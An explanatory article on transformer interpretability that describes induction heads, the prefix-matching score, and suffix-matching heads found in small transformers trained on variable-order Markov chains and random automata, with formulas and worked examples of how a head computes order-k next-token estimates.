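# Attention heads that match suffixes, and how they relate to induction heads

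## Attention heads, induction heads and prediction from repeated context

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the tokens so far. A token is a word or a piece of a word, and a model's vocabulary is the set of tokens it can handle. Most current language models are transformers, neural networks that pass a sequence through a stack of layers. Every layer contains attention heads, the components that carry information from one position in the sequence to another.

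A suffix-matching head is an attention head that attends to the tokens that came right after earlier copies of the last few tokens. If a text ends in "on the", and "on the" has occurred twice before, the head attends to the word that followed each earlier occurrence. Zhou, Tian and Diggavi (2024), in *Transformers Learn Variable-order Markov Chains in-Context*, described such heads in small transformers they trained on random sequences. The simpler and much better known induction head does the same with a single token, so the explanation starts with it.

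### From tokens to attention weights

Inside a transformer, each position has its own vector, a list of hundreds to tens of thousands of numbers. The vector begins as an encoding of the token at that position, and every layer adds something to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream and treat it as a communication channel. A component reads from the stream through a linear map and adds its result back in, and any later component can read that result. Each head works on a small part of the vector, so the vector can hold different pieces of information without them interfering. The vector at one token's position can therefore also carry a record of the token before it, which induction heads rely on.

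Each layer has an attention part, made up of several heads that run in parallel, and a feed-forward part, which processes each position separately. Only the heads move information between positions. The standard formulas, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, set out in their survey of the field, go as follows. Take a head at position i, the query position, and write h for the vectors in the residual stream. Matrices that the model learned in training turn these vectors into a query, keys and values:

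$$q_i = W_Q h_i, \qquad k_j = W_K h_j, \qquad v_j = W_V h_j$$

The head scores each position j by the dot product of the query with that position's key. The softmax function then turns the scores into weights:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d})}$$

Here d is the length of the query and key vectors. The sum stops at i because a language model has no access to tokens that come later. The weights are positive and add up to one, so the head computes a weighted average of the values, and it adds this average, after one more linear map, to the stream at position i:

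$$\text{output}_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij} v_j$$

Elhage and colleagues point out that the four matrices have two separable functions. The query and key matrices determine where the head attends, and the value and output matrices determine what it copies from there.

### Attention by position and attention by content

Some heads attend by position alone. A previous-token head at position i puts nearly all its attention weight on position i − 1, whatever token is there. It is the simplest lag-copy head, a head that copies the token a fixed number of steps back. Elhage and colleagues found a few mainly positional heads even in one-layer models.

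To get such a pattern, the score must not depend on which tokens are present. Many models use rotary position embeddings, which rotate each query and key by an angle that grows with its position, so that the score reflects the distance between the two. For the score to reflect only the distance, the queries must be the same at every position apart from this rotation, and so must the keys. The head therefore has to read a part of the residual stream that stays constant from token to token. Fittschen, Messner and colleagues (2026), in *What Survives the Reset*, traced this constant in a 12-layer model to the feed-forward part of the first layer. When they set that part's output to zero, the weight that one previous-token head put on the preceding position fell from 0.99 to 0.03. When they replaced the output with its average, which keeps the constant and discards everything else, the weight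 was 1.00.

Other heads attend by content, so their scores depend mostly on which tokens are at the two positions and little on the distance between them. In the simplest case, the query and key both encode token identity, and the head attends to earlier occurrences of the current token.

To predict the next token, a head that attends to an earlier occurrence of the current token is looking one position too early. Suppose the sequence so far is A B C A B. A head at the second B that attends to the first B retrieves a B, which the model already has. The useful token is the C that came after the first B.

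### The induction circuit

Two heads in different layers solve this problem together. The first is a previous-token head. At every position it copies the identity of the preceding token into the residual stream, with this result:

| Position | Token | Mark left by the previous-token head |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | A | none |
| 2 | B | "preceded by A" |
| 3 | C | "preceded by B" |
| 4 | A | "preceded by C" |
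| 5 | B | "preceded by A" |

The second head, in a later layer, is the induction head. It computes its keys from the marks and its query from the current token. At position 5 the current token is B, so the query matches the key at position 3, which carries the mark "preceded by B". If the match scores 5 and the other four positions score 0, the softmax puts about 97 per cent of the weight on position 3. The head then copies the token there, C, into the stream at position 5, which raises the model's probability for C. Elhage and colleagues describe the key as computed from tokens shifted one step back. When the current token had not occurred before, the heads they studied attended to a special token at the start of the text and contributed nothing.

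A single layer cannot do this, because the score between two positions depends only on the vectors at those positions, and in the first layer the vector for C contains nothing about B. An earlier component has to add that information. Many heads in one-layer models do copy tokens (Elhage and colleagues counted 10 copying heads out of 12 in one model), but they attend to tokens that are plausible continuations according to statistics learned in training. The induction rule holds for any A and B, including pairs that never occurred together in the training data.

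Elhage and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic found the circuit in 2021 in two-layer transformers without feed-forward parts. They tested it on a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, where knowing which words usually go together doesn't help, and the heads still attended to the right places. For *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), Olsson, Elhage and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training, the largest with 13 billion parameters. They argued that induction heads may account for most in-context learning, meaning the improvement in a model's predictions as the preceding text grows longer. Their evidence is causal for small models without feed-forward parts, where disabling the heads greatly reduced the improvement, but they acknowledge that it is correlational for large models.

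Their paper also includes an outside replication by Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, a non-profit AI safety laboratory, which tests the account more directly than looking at attention patterns does. Scherlis replaced the real attention weights of heads in two-layer models with idealized ones and measured how much of the performance lost by removing each head this recovered. For the previous-token head, attending only to the token one step back recovered 99 per cent. For the induction head, exact matching of one token, with attention going to the start of the text when nothing matched, recovered only about 65 per cent, and adding two-token matches recovered another 10 per cent. The one-token account is therefore right but incomplete, even in very small models.

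### The prefix-matching score

To detect induction heads in bulk, researchers feed a model repeated sequences of random tokens and compute each head's prefix-matching score from where it attends during the repeat. Fittschen and colleagues use 16 sequences of 128 random tokens, each repeated once, and define the score as the average attention weight from a token in the repeat to the token that followed its first occurrence. A head that spread its attention evenly over 128 positions would score about 0.008, and a model with random weights scored 0.006. They count a head as an induction head if it scores above 0.3, and one in the sixth layer of their English-trained model reached 0.70. Olsson and colleagues used 25 random tokens repeated four times. They also required copying, meaning that the head raises the probability of the token it attends to.

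In practice the scores form a continuum with a group of clearly high ones, and the cut-off is a convention. The test still works well on other models. Tom Lieberum applied the same criterion to the public models GPT-2 and GPT-Neo and found candidate heads mostly from the middle layers onward.

A head that matches one token and a head that requires three matching tokens in a row will get nearly the same score. In 128 draws from a vocabulary of about 16,000, the size Fittschen and colleagues use, some token appears twice by chance in only about two sequences out of five. So almost everywhere in the repeat, if the current token matches an earlier one, the two tokens before it match as well. A high score therefore shows that a head continues repeated text, but not how much of that text the head compares.

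### When one token is too little

The difference between matching one word and matching a longer suffix matters in ordinary text because common words have many successors. Take the unfinished sentence "She put the cup on the table, took the bread, set the bread on the table, found the knife and laid the knife on the". Before the final "the", the word has occurred seven times, followed once by "cup" and twice each by "table", "bread" and "knife". An induction head that split its attention evenly over these seven successors would produce a three-way tie. A head that matched the last two words, "on the", would find two earlier occurrences, both followed by "table".

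The last k tokens of a sequence are its suffix of length k. Write s for the current suffix, N(s) for the number of times it has occurred earlier in the sequence, and N(s, a) for the number of those times that token a came next. The order-k estimate of the probability of a is

$$\hat p_k(a) = \frac{N(s, a)}{N(s)}$$

In the example, the order-1 estimate for "table" is 2/7 and the order-2 estimate is 1. The order-3 estimate does not exist, because "knife on the" has not occurred before. A longer suffix is more specific but has fewer earlier occurrences to count. The count drops quickly with length because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens already allows 2.5 billion suffixes of length two.

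It is hard to tell which estimate a model uses on natural text, because no one knows the true probabilities. So researchers train small transformers on Markov chains, which are random sequences generated by a rule the researchers choose. In a chain of order k, the next token depends only on the last k tokens. With three possible tokens and k = 2, there are nine possible suffixes, each with its own probabilities for the next token. *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* (2024) uses chains of order 1 whose probabilities change from sequence to sequence, so the network cannot memorize them and has to estimate them from the current sequence. Two-layer transformers trained on this task predicted almost as well as the best possible predictor.

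In a variable-order Markov chain, the number of past tokens that matter depends on what those tokens are. Take the tokens a, b and c again, and suppose that after a or c, the last token alone determines the next token's probabilities, while after b, the token before it matters too. The relevant suffixes are then a, c, ab, bb and cb. *Context-Tree-Based Lossy Compression and Its Application to CSI Representation* (2021) gives the two conditions for such a list. No entry may be the ending of another, and every possible history must end in one of them, so each history ends in exactly one entry. The entries form the leaves of a tree, called the context tree, which is read backwards from the latest token. *Context-tree weighting and Bayesian Context Trees* (2022) uses a larger example, a chain with three symbols in which up to five past symbols can matter.

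Treating the small chain as a fixed chain of order 2, and always counting matches of length two, would eventually give the right answer but would waste data. After an a, this method keeps separate counts for aa, ba and ca, although all three have the same successor probabilities. If the three are equally common, each count grows about a third as fast as a single pooled count would. Zhou and colleagues raise this objection. They also consider variable order the better model of natural language, where some words nearly determine the next word and others, like "the", narrow it down very little.

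### Prefix, suffix and n-gram

The literature has two opposite names for the string that a head matches. Interpretability researchers call it a prefix because it comes before the token to be predicted. In data compression and Markov chain theory, it is called a suffix because it ends the sequence so far. For example, "on the" is a prefix of "on the table" and a suffix of the broken-off sentence above. "Suffix" is more exact when counting back from the latest token, and "prefix" is hard to avoid only in the established term "prefix-matching score". Some authors write "context" instead.

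Olsson and colleagues' definition of prefix matching also contains an error. They write that the head attends to tokens that "were followed by" the current token, but in A B … A the head attends to B, which *came after* the earlier A. Only this second reading fits their own explanation that the head attends to the token induction would suggest comes next. A correction in September 2022 introduced the error by replacing a phrase that had been right.

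Papers also number n-grams differently. An n-gram is a string of n tokens, so a bigram has two. The "bigram strategy" in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* counts pairs of one known token and one predicted token, so it is the order-1 estimate. *Transformers on Markov Data* (2024) calls this the conditional 1-gram, and calls a head that matches k tokens a k-th order induction head. In *In-Context Language Learning* (2024), a head that matches the most recent 2-gram compares two known tokens, so it is a suffix-matching head with k = 2.

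## Suffix-matching heads in transformers trained on synthetic sequences

Variable-order chains are a demanding test for suffix matching because the number of past tokens that matter depends on the context. A network has to work out that number as well as the probabilities of the next token. Zhou and colleagues trained small transformers on thousands of these chains, compared their predictions with the best possible ones, and examined where the attention heads attended. They released the work in October 2024 and a revised version in March 2026, shortly before it appeared at AISTATS, a conference on machine learning and statistics.

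### Random context trees as training data

The sequences use a three-letter alphabet, and each follows its own random context tree. The tree grows from the empty suffix. Each suffix either becomes final, with probability 0.15, or splits into three longer ones, one for each letter that could stand before it. Splitting ends at a maximum length D, which Zhou and colleagues set to 3, 4 or 5. Each final suffix gets its own randomly drawn probabilities for the next letter. With D = 5, there is a 44 per cent chance (0.85 to the fifth power) that finding these probabilities for a given history requires all of its last five letters.

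The training data came from 20,000 trees, each of which generated a sequence of 5,120 letters. The sequences were cut into windows of 512 letters, or 1,536 letters for D = 5, because long suffixes need more text before they recur often enough to count. This gave 200,000 short windows or 60,000 long ones.

The transformers had one to six layers, eight heads per layer, and 64-dimensional vectors (128-dimensional for D = 5). They learned by ordinary next-token prediction, so the training objective did not refer to suffixes or matching. In the first version, the test sequences came from 2,048 new trees, so memorized probabilities did not help.

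### The effect of depth

Zhou and colleagues measure prediction by the compression rate, which is the average of ln(1/p) over the whole window, where p is the probability the network gave to the letter that actually came next. The name comes from data compression, where a better predictor allows a shorter encoding. Guessing evenly among three letters gives a rate of ln 3, or about 1.099. No predictor can reach zero, because the chain is random and the average includes the start of the window, where there is hardly anything to count yet.

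The best achievable rate comes from context-tree weighting (CTW), an algorithm that averages the estimates from suffixes of all lengths and is optimal for trees drawn by this rule. The first version gives these rates:

| Maximum suffix length D | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers | 6 layers | CTW |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 0.937 | 0.730 | 0.722 | 0.726 | 0.717 |
| 4 | 0.967 | 0.783 | 0.776 | 0.777 | 0.760 |
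| 5 | 0.966 | 0.757 | 0.744 | 0.744 | 0.740 |

For D = 5, one layer covers 37 per cent of the distance between even guessing and the optimum. Two layers cover 95 per cent and four layers 99 per cent. After that, extra layers bring no visible gain, and for D = 3 the six-layer network is slightly worse than the four-layer one. (The rows are not comparable with each other, since the D = 5 networks had longer windows and larger vectors.)

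The large improvement comes from adding a second layer, which first makes an induction circuit possible. A one-layer model can still estimate how common each letter is in the sequence by averaging over all earlier tokens, and this probably accounts for much of its advantage over guessing.

Older prediction methods that rely on the longest matching suffix did much worse than the deeper networks, so the networks must do something better than follow the longest match. One of these methods, prediction by partial matching, uses the counts for the longest suffix it considers and falls back on a shorter one when the next letter has never followed that suffix before. With only three letters, nearly every suffix has soon been seen before, so the method stays at its maximum length. A maximum that is too short leaves out relevant letters, while one that is long enough wastes data, as any fixed-order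 count does.

Zhou, Tian and Diggavi (2026) report in *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Understanding Transformers’ In-Context Learning...*, the published version of the work, that attention-only networks appear insufficient for variable-order chains, in contrast to earlier results on fixed-order chains. Zhou and colleagues' 2025 workshop slides include the comparison for D = 3, in which two-layer networks without feed-forward layers fell short. These networks had eight heads in the first layer and either four or one in the second. So the feed-forward layers have to further process what the heads collect from the sequence.

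### Stripes and spots

Zhou and colleagues plotted attention maps to see what the heads collect. Each row represents a query position, each column represents a position the head can attend to, and colour shows the attention weight. The main diagonal shows each position's attention to itself.

Some heads produce stripes parallel to the diagonal and a few places away from it, because they attend the same short distance back at every position, regardless of the letters there. The workshop slides show two of these heads for positions from about 300 to 360. One has a single thin stripe, with weights up to about 0.8, and is a plain lag-copy head. The other has a broader stripe, with weights up to about 0.6, and copies a blend of several neighbouring letters.

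Stripes usually appear in the first or second layer. Zhou and colleagues interpret them as heads assembling the suffix by copying the last few letters into the vector at the current position, where a later head can use them. They call the resulting blend a "soft" suffix. A blend can still keep the order of the letters if its weights are unequal. For example, weights of 0.6 on the latest letter and 0.3 on the one before produce different blends for the histories ab and ba, whereas equal weights would produce the same blend for both.

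Other heads, usually in the second layer or above, produce scattered spots. The attended positions change from row to row with no fixed distance between them, so the letters must determine the pattern. The weights are also much smaller. In the example on the slides, the colour scale ends at about 0.08, a tenth of the value for the thin stripe.

### The check at positions 350 and 362

Zhou and colleagues tested what the spots correspond to in one of these heads. For query position 350, they marked every place in the sequence where the same three letters occurred as at the query, then plotted the head's attention weights over the marks. The head attended to the same positions they had marked, and this was also true for query position 362. The weights varied somewhat among the matches for each query. Position 350 had more matches than position 362, which is normal in a Markov chain because some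 suffixes are more common than others.

This interpretation would explain the small weights. Three letters form 27 suffixes of length three, so if all were equally common, a query at position 350 would have about 13 earlier matches. Equal attention to 13 positions gives each a weight of 0.077, close to the top of the colour scale. In a three-letter chain, the head spreads its attention over many correct positions, which it must do for its output to reflect how often each letter followed the suffix. An induction head tested on a repeated random sequence can put most of its weight on one position because only one is correct.

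The check also shows that the head matches suffixes of three letters. A head that compared only the last two letters would attend to about 39 positions, most of them unmarked. A head that required four matching letters would attend to about four positions and give no weight to most of the marked ones. Zhou and colleagues found several other heads with the same kind of pattern but different suffix lengths, which suits a task where the relevant length varies.

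If the head weighted all matches equally and copied the letter after each one, its output would be exactly the order-3 estimate. Because the weights vary, the trained head computes something close to that estimate, but not identical. Suppose there are four matches, followed by a, a, b and c. The share for a is 0.5 with equal weights, but 0.6 with weights of 0.35, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.15. The weights could vary because the head attends slightly more to matches at certain distances, or because it is somewhat sensitive to the fourth letter back.

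Two rows from one head are enough to rule out coincidence, since no unrelated rule would pick out the same dozen or so positions among 350, but they don't show how reliably the head matches suffixes elsewhere in the sequence or in sequences from other trees. A score averaged over all query positions, like the prefix-matching score but with a separate value for each suffix length, would measure that reliability.

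An attention map also does not show what a head copies from the places it attends to, because the value and output matrices determine that separately. This matters here because the network that Zhou and colleagues later built by hand gathers statistics on both the letters that follow a suffix and the letters that precede it. Only the statistics on the letters that follow directly estimate the next letter.

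### Pair matching in networks trained on random automata

Ekin Akyürek and three colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found the same kind of head in a different task, some months before the first version of the Markov chain work. Their paper, *In-Context Language Learning*, uses sequences from random finite automata. Each automaton is a set of states connected by arrows, and each arrow carries a symbol. At each step the automaton picks one of the arrows leaving its current state, emits that arrow's symbol and moves to the state the arrow points to. An observer sees the symbols but not the states.

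Akyürek and colleagues sampled automata with 4 to 12 states and 4 to 18 symbols. Each state has one to four outgoing transitions, all equally likely. Each training example contains 10 to 20 strings from one automaton, about 380 symbols in total, and the test automata do not appear in training. As in the Markov chain experiments, no architecture did noticeably well with a single layer, and the transformers kept improving as layers were added.

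In a context tree, the last few letters always fix the probabilities of the next one, but in an automaton, the same recent symbols can leave the machine in different states. Suppose the pair n h leads to state 3 at one point in the text, where k or m can follow, and to state 7 at another, where only p can. A predictor that tracks the machine's state would keep these cases apart, while one that only counts what followed n h would mix them. The automaton can therefore be used to test which of these a predictor does, which a context tree does not allow.

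The attention plot is from a network with eight layers and one head per layer, so each layer has a single attention map. The plot covers positions 50 to 80 of a test sequence and shows the automaton's state next to each symbol. The heads in layers 2 and 3 both attend to the previous token, and together they give each position a record of the two symbols before it. In the sequence c n h k, for example, the position of h holds a record of n after layer 2, and the position of k holds a record of h. In layer 3, the head at k attends to the position of h and copies both h and the record of n.

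The head in layer 5 uses these records. In the plotted example, the text ends in n h, and the head attends to every symbol that directly followed an earlier n h, as a suffix-matching head with k = 2 should. The network has to chain its copying heads because it has only one head per layer. Eight heads in one layer, as in the Markov chain experiments, can copy from different distances at once, which fits the good results of the two-layer networks there.

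The layer-5 head attended to the symbols that followed n h whether or not the automaton had produced them in the same state, and it did not appear to prefer those from the same state. Akyürek and colleagues point out that a model inferring the true process might be expected to select symbols by state, so the finding favours the simpler account, in which the head gathers symbols to be counted.

They also acknowledge that an attention map can be compatible with counting without showing that the network counts. So they trained probes, which are small separate networks that predict a given quantity from a model's internal vectors. The probes recovered the proportion of times a symbol had followed the last one or two symbols more accurately from transformers than from the other architectures. Transformers had no clear advantage for the raw number of occurrences. This difference is what one would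 expect from an attention head, because its weights add up to one. It therefore returns a proportion, and three matches out of four look the same as thirty out of forty.

Another probe classified whether the automaton had been in the same state at two positions, and it did this better with transformers than with other models. The network therefore contains information about the state, even if the layer-5 head does not visibly use it. This does not necessarily mean that the network has reconstructed the automaton, because the recent symbols alone are a good clue to the state.

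The transformers' predictions give some support to the counting account. They were compared with other predictions by total variation distance, which is 0 for identical probability distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. A 12-layer transformer's predictions were on average 0.21 from those of a model that counts what followed earlier occurrences of the last two symbols, 0.31 from those of an algorithm that tries to infer the automaton, and 0.36 from the true probabilities. A two-layer transformer's predictions were closer to one-symbol matching (0.20) than to two-symbol matching (0.25). These averages cover only the first 100 symbols, where even an ideal predictor would still be unsure which automaton had generated the sequence, so some of the distance from the true probabilities is unavoidable.

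### From a head's attention to the network's method

In *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) give reasons to be cautious about inferring how a network solves its task from a clean attention pattern. They studied transformers that predict sequences of brackets, in which every bracket must close in the right order, so ( [ ] ) is valid and ( [ ) ] is not. The obvious method is to keep track of the open brackets and attend to the last one still open, and earlier researchers had reported attention patterns of this kind.

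Wen and colleagues proved that a two-layer transformer can predict optimally without any such pattern. Its second layer can attend evenly to all positions if the contributions of each opening bracket and its closing partner cancel out, so that the sum depends only on the brackets still open. In their experiments, attention patterns varied widely among networks with at least 97 per cent accuracy, and most did not resemble the obvious method. They conclude that an attention pattern can be "nearly randomized" while the network keeps working.

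For suffix matching, this means another network could reach the same compression rate without any head whose spots line up so neatly. The observation at positions 350 and 362 is still correct whatever the rest of the network does, because it only describes where one head attends. More evidence is needed to connect that head to the network's prediction. Wen and colleagues criticize methods that examine single components in isolation, and say their criticism does not contradict work that traces whole circuits.

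That evidence usually comes from ablation, which means disabling a head and measuring how much worse the network performs. Neither Zhou and colleagues nor Akyürek and colleagues report ablating individual heads. If the length-3 head matters, removing it should hurt predictions most in contexts where exactly three letters determine the next one, and hardly at all where one letter is enough. This test could still understate the head's role, because every three-letter match is also a two-letter match, and a head that matches two letters would still pick up some of the same information.

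With a small alphabet, a head could match suffixes without any general ability to compare tokens. There are only 27 possible suffixes of length three, so the network could learn a separate rule for each one, for example linking every abc to earlier places marked abc. Its attention map would look exactly the same as that of a head that compares tokens. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 125 trillion such suffixes, too many for separate rules, so a head that matched three arbitrary tokens in a language model would have to compare them one by one.

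## How a head matches a suffix and averages what followed

Zhou and colleagues interpret the stripes in their attention maps as copying and the spots as matching. They then design a network by hand that does both exactly. They specify every matrix in its first two layers and prove that these layers produce the order-k estimate for several values of k at once. The proof shows that a transformer can compute these estimates, but they leave to future work whether training would arrive at the same matrices.

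A sequence of nine letters is enough to follow the computation:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Letter | a | b | c | a | b | b | c | a | b |

The query position is 9, and the network has to predict the letter at position 10.

### Copying the last tokens to every position

Each letter enters the network as a one-hot vector with one entry per letter of the alphabet. The entry for that letter is 1 and the others are 0, so in a three-letter alphabet b becomes (0, 1, 0). The vector at each position also holds a code for the position and some empty space.

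The first layer has one lag-copy head for each step back, up to the longest suffix the network should match. The position code places position i at the angle iπ/N on a circle, where N is the length of the window. Head m turns the query's code back by m steps and compares it with the codes of the positions up to the query. The dot product of two codes depends only on the angle between them and is largest when the angles coincide, so the head attends to the position m steps back. It copies the letter from there into a block of the vector reserved for that distance. With k such heads, the vector at position i becomes a stack of k + 1 letters:

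$$h_i = (x_i;\; x_{i-1};\; x_{i-2};\; \dots;\; x_{i-k})$$

With three copying heads, four of the stacks in the example look like this:

| Position | Own letter | 1 back | 2 back | 3 back |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | c | b | a | none |
| 6 | b | b | a | c |
| 7 | c | b | b | a |
| 9 | b | a | c | b |

The stack preserves the order of the letters perfectly because every distance has its own block. The "soft" suffixes in the trained networks are blends that preserve the order less cleanly.

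Neighbouring positions have almost the same angle, so copying by rotation takes very large weights. In a window of 512 letters, the right position scores higher than its neighbours by only about two parts in 100,000, and the scores must be multiplied by about 280,000 before that position gets 99 per cent of the attention. D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues (2026), in *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams*, build the same circuit more simply by giving each head a table with one score per distance. A score of about 11 at the right distance and 0 at all others is then enough to give the right position 99 per cent of the attention.

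### Comparing the suffix with earlier strings

In the second layer, the matching head uses the same stack in two different ways. At the query position, it takes the current letter and the k − 1 letters before it, which together are the current suffix. At each candidate position j, it takes the k letters just before j and leaves out the letter at j itself. For k = 2, without the rows and columns of zeros that only pad them to size, the matrices are

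$$W_Q = \begin{pmatrix} I & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & I & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_K = c\begin{pmatrix} 0 & I & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & I \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_V = \begin{pmatrix} I & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Each column of blocks corresponds to one level of the stack. An identity matrix I passes that level on unchanged, and a 0 drops it. The attention scale c sets how strongly score differences affect the weights.

At position 9, the query matrix picks out b and a, the letters at positions 9 and 8. At position 6, the key matrix also picks out b and a, from positions 5 and 4. The value matrix picks out b, the letter at position 6.

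The dot product of two one-hot vectors is 1 if they stand for the same letter and 0 otherwise. The score between query position i and candidate position j is therefore c times the number of places where the two strings agree:

$$q_i \cdot k_j = c \sum_{r=1}^{k} \mathbf{1}\left[x_{i-r+1} = x_{j-r}\right]$$

(The bold 1 equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 if it does not. The factor √d in the standard attention formula only rescales c.)

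The head compares letters position by position, so a candidate that follows "b a" scores zero against the suffix "a b", even though the letters are the same. Distance doesn't affect the score, so a match 400 positions back counts as much as one 4 positions back. This is right for a chain whose probabilities stay the same throughout the sequence.

The identity matrices test whether two letters are the same, so the head needs no separate rule for each suffix. Zhou and colleagues mention and reject an alternative with one head per possible suffix, which would require 243 heads for five-letter suffixes from a three-letter alphabet.

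### The one-step offset

The key stops one position short of the candidate for the same reason as in the induction circuit. Without this offset, the head would attend to positions 2, 5 and 9, where "a b" ends, and retrieve only the current letter b. Position 9, the current position, would always match because any string matches itself.

With the offset, the head attends to positions 3 and 6 and copies the letters that followed "a b". The offset also means the first layer has to look k steps back for a suffix of k letters, because the key includes the letter k steps back, while the query only goes back k − 1 steps.

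The query position can still match itself. If a sequence ends in "a a", the final a follows another a, so a head with k = 1 correctly counts it.

The printed formula for these heads in *In-Context Language Learning* is off by one position. It lines up the two strings correctly but starts the comparison at the token before the current one, which leaves the current token out of the match. The accompanying text describes the correct behaviour.

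### From scores to frequencies

Here are the candidates for k = 2 in the example. Positions 1 and 2 are missing because fewer than two letters come before them. D'Angelo and colleagues exclude such positions by giving them a large negative score.

| Position | Two letters before it | Places that agree with "a b" | Letter at the position | Weight for very large c |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | a b | 2 | c | 1/2 |
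| 4 | b c | 0 | a | 0 |
| 5 | c a | 0 | b | 0 |
| 6 | a b | 2 | b | 1/2 |
| 7 | b b | 1 | c | 0 |
| 8 | b c | 0 | a | 0 |
| 9 | c a | 0 | b | 0 |

The last column follows from the softmax. Write r(j) for the number of agreeing places at position j. The weight on j is

$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{c\,r(j)}}{\sum_m e^{c\,r(m)}} = \frac{e^{-c\,(k-r(j))}}{\sum_m e^{-c\,(k-r(m))}}$$

where the second form comes from dividing top and bottom by e to the power ck. For an exact match, r(j) equals k and the numerator is 1. For any other candidate, the exponent is negative and the numerator shrinks towards zero as c grows. Each exact match contributes 1 to the denominator, so the denominator approaches N(s), the number of earlier occurrences of the suffix s. Every exact match therefore ends up with the weight 1/N(s), and everything else with zero.

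Convergence is fast. At c = 5, positions 3 and 6 already share 99.7 per cent of the weight in the example, and most of the rest goes to position 7, which agrees in one place. (At smaller scales, such partial matches have a noticeable influence on the prediction.)

The softmax also turns separate agreements into a joint condition. Each additional agreement adds c to the score, which multiplies the weight by e^c. A candidate that agrees in only one of two places therefore gets far less than half the weight of one that agrees in both.

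The head then averages the letters at the positions it attends to. In the example it averages (0, 0, 1) for c and (0, 1, 0) for b, and the result is (0, 1/2, 1/2). In general, the entry for letter a is the share of exact matches that a followed:

$$\sum_j A_{ij}\,\mathbf{1}[x_j = a] \;\longrightarrow\; \frac{N(s,a)}{N(s)} = \hat p_k(a)$$

This is the order-k estimate. The softmax divides by N(s). *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* uses a simplified model without a softmax for its mathematical analysis, and there the same comparison produces the raw counts N(s, a).

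If the suffix has not occurred before, there is no order-k estimate, but the attention weights still add up to one. A very sharp head then attends to the candidates that match the suffix in the most positions.

### Matching one, two and three letters

The length of the suffix changes the prediction considerably, even in nine letters:

| Suffix | Positions that follow an earlier copy | Letters there | Prediction |
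| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| b | 3, 6, 7 | c, b, c | c 2/3, b 1/3 |
| a b | 3, 6 | c, b | b 1/2, c 1/2 |
| c a b | 6 | b | b 1 |

A head that matches one letter gives c the highest probability. Matching two letters produces a tie, and matching three makes the head predict b with certainty, but from a single match. Every position that matches a longer suffix also matches the shorter ones, so each additional letter can only remove matches.

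Matching a fourth letter gives the same result, because "b c a b" also occurs once before, at positions 2 to 5, and is followed by the same b. The last five letters, "b b c a b", have not occurred before. A sharp head with k = 5 would therefore attend to position 6, where four of the five letters match. It would predict b as firmly as it would from an exact match, so its output alone does not show whether the match was exact.

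A standard transformer ends with another softmax, so turning these frequencies into the network's final prediction takes one more step. If the frequencies 2/3 for c, 1/3 for b and 0 for a went straight into that softmax, the result would be about 0.45, 0.32 and 0.23, which is much too flat. The published constructions mostly avoid the problem by leaving out the final softmax or replacing it with a different function. *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* suggests in a footnote that the frequencies be multiplied by a constant first, which in practice can come close to the best possible predictions. With a constant of 2.1, for example, the probabilities become roughly 0.57, 0.29 and 0.14.

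### The same circuit in trained networks

To look for this circuit in networks that had learned from data, D'Angelo and colleagues trained two kinds of two-layer transformer on fixed-order chains with k = 2 and an alphabet of five. One was a standard transformer with 64-dimensional vectors and a feed-forward part. The other was a "disentangled" transformer, which has no feed-forward part and appends each head's output to the vector instead of adding it. The learned matrices are easy to read in this design because each head's output has its own place in the vector.

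In both networks, one first-layer head learned to copy from one step back and another from two steps back, and the second layer matched contexts. In the disentangled network, the second layer's combined query-key matrix also had the predicted form, with blocks close to identity matrices one step off the diagonal. This is stronger evidence than an attention map because the matrix contains the one-step offset and the letter-by-letter comparison. Unlike heads in the sharp limit, the trained heads also gave weight to partial matches on some tasks.

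These results cover small alphabets, where a network has room for a separate entry per letter. *Transformers on Markov Data* gives a version of the construction whose vectors have (k + 2)S + k + 1 entries for a vocabulary of S tokens. With k = 3, that is 19 entries for three letters and 250,004 for 50,000 tokens, many times more than current language models use. A language model would have to represent tokens with shorter, partly overlapping codes, so comparing two different tokens would no longer give a score of exactly zero. The comparison could still work, but it would need a scale large enough to separate true matches from accidental similarity.

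### The relation to induction heads

When k = 1, the construction is the ordinary induction circuit, with one previous-token head in the first layer. A larger k adds more copies to the stack and more blocks to the comparison.

*The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* distinguishes induction heads by how many matches they use. It describes the induction heads of earlier work as retrieving the token after the *most recent* occurrence of the current token. A statistical induction head uses *all* earlier occurrences to compute the probabilities of the next token. In the example, the most recent earlier b is at position 6 and c follows it, so a head that copies from one place predicts only c. A statistical induction head gives c a probability of 2/3 and b 1/3.

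Averaging what followed every match and copying what followed a single match give the same result when the current token has occurred only once before, as in most tests with repeated random text. They differ in a random chain, where the average becomes more accurate as matches accumulate but a single copied token remains one random draw, however long the sequence is.

The score in the construction produces the statistical kind because all exact matches get the same score. To single out the most recent match, a head would need a score that also depends on distance. A mild preference for nearby matches would produce an intermediate case, with unequal weights on several matches, much like those of the trained head at positions 350 and 362.

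The small networks in that paper, trained on chains with two or three possible tokens, learn the statistical kind. By the end of training, each position in the first layer attends to the one before it. In the second layer, the last position attends to the tokens that followed earlier copies of its own token.

For longer suffixes, *Transformers on Markov Data* supplies a formal definition. Let T be the last position. An attention layer with one head realizes a **k-th order induction head** if, for every input sequence and every position n, the attention from T to n is at its maximum exactly when

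$$x_{n-j} = x_{T-j+1} \quad \text{for every } j = 1, \dots, k$$

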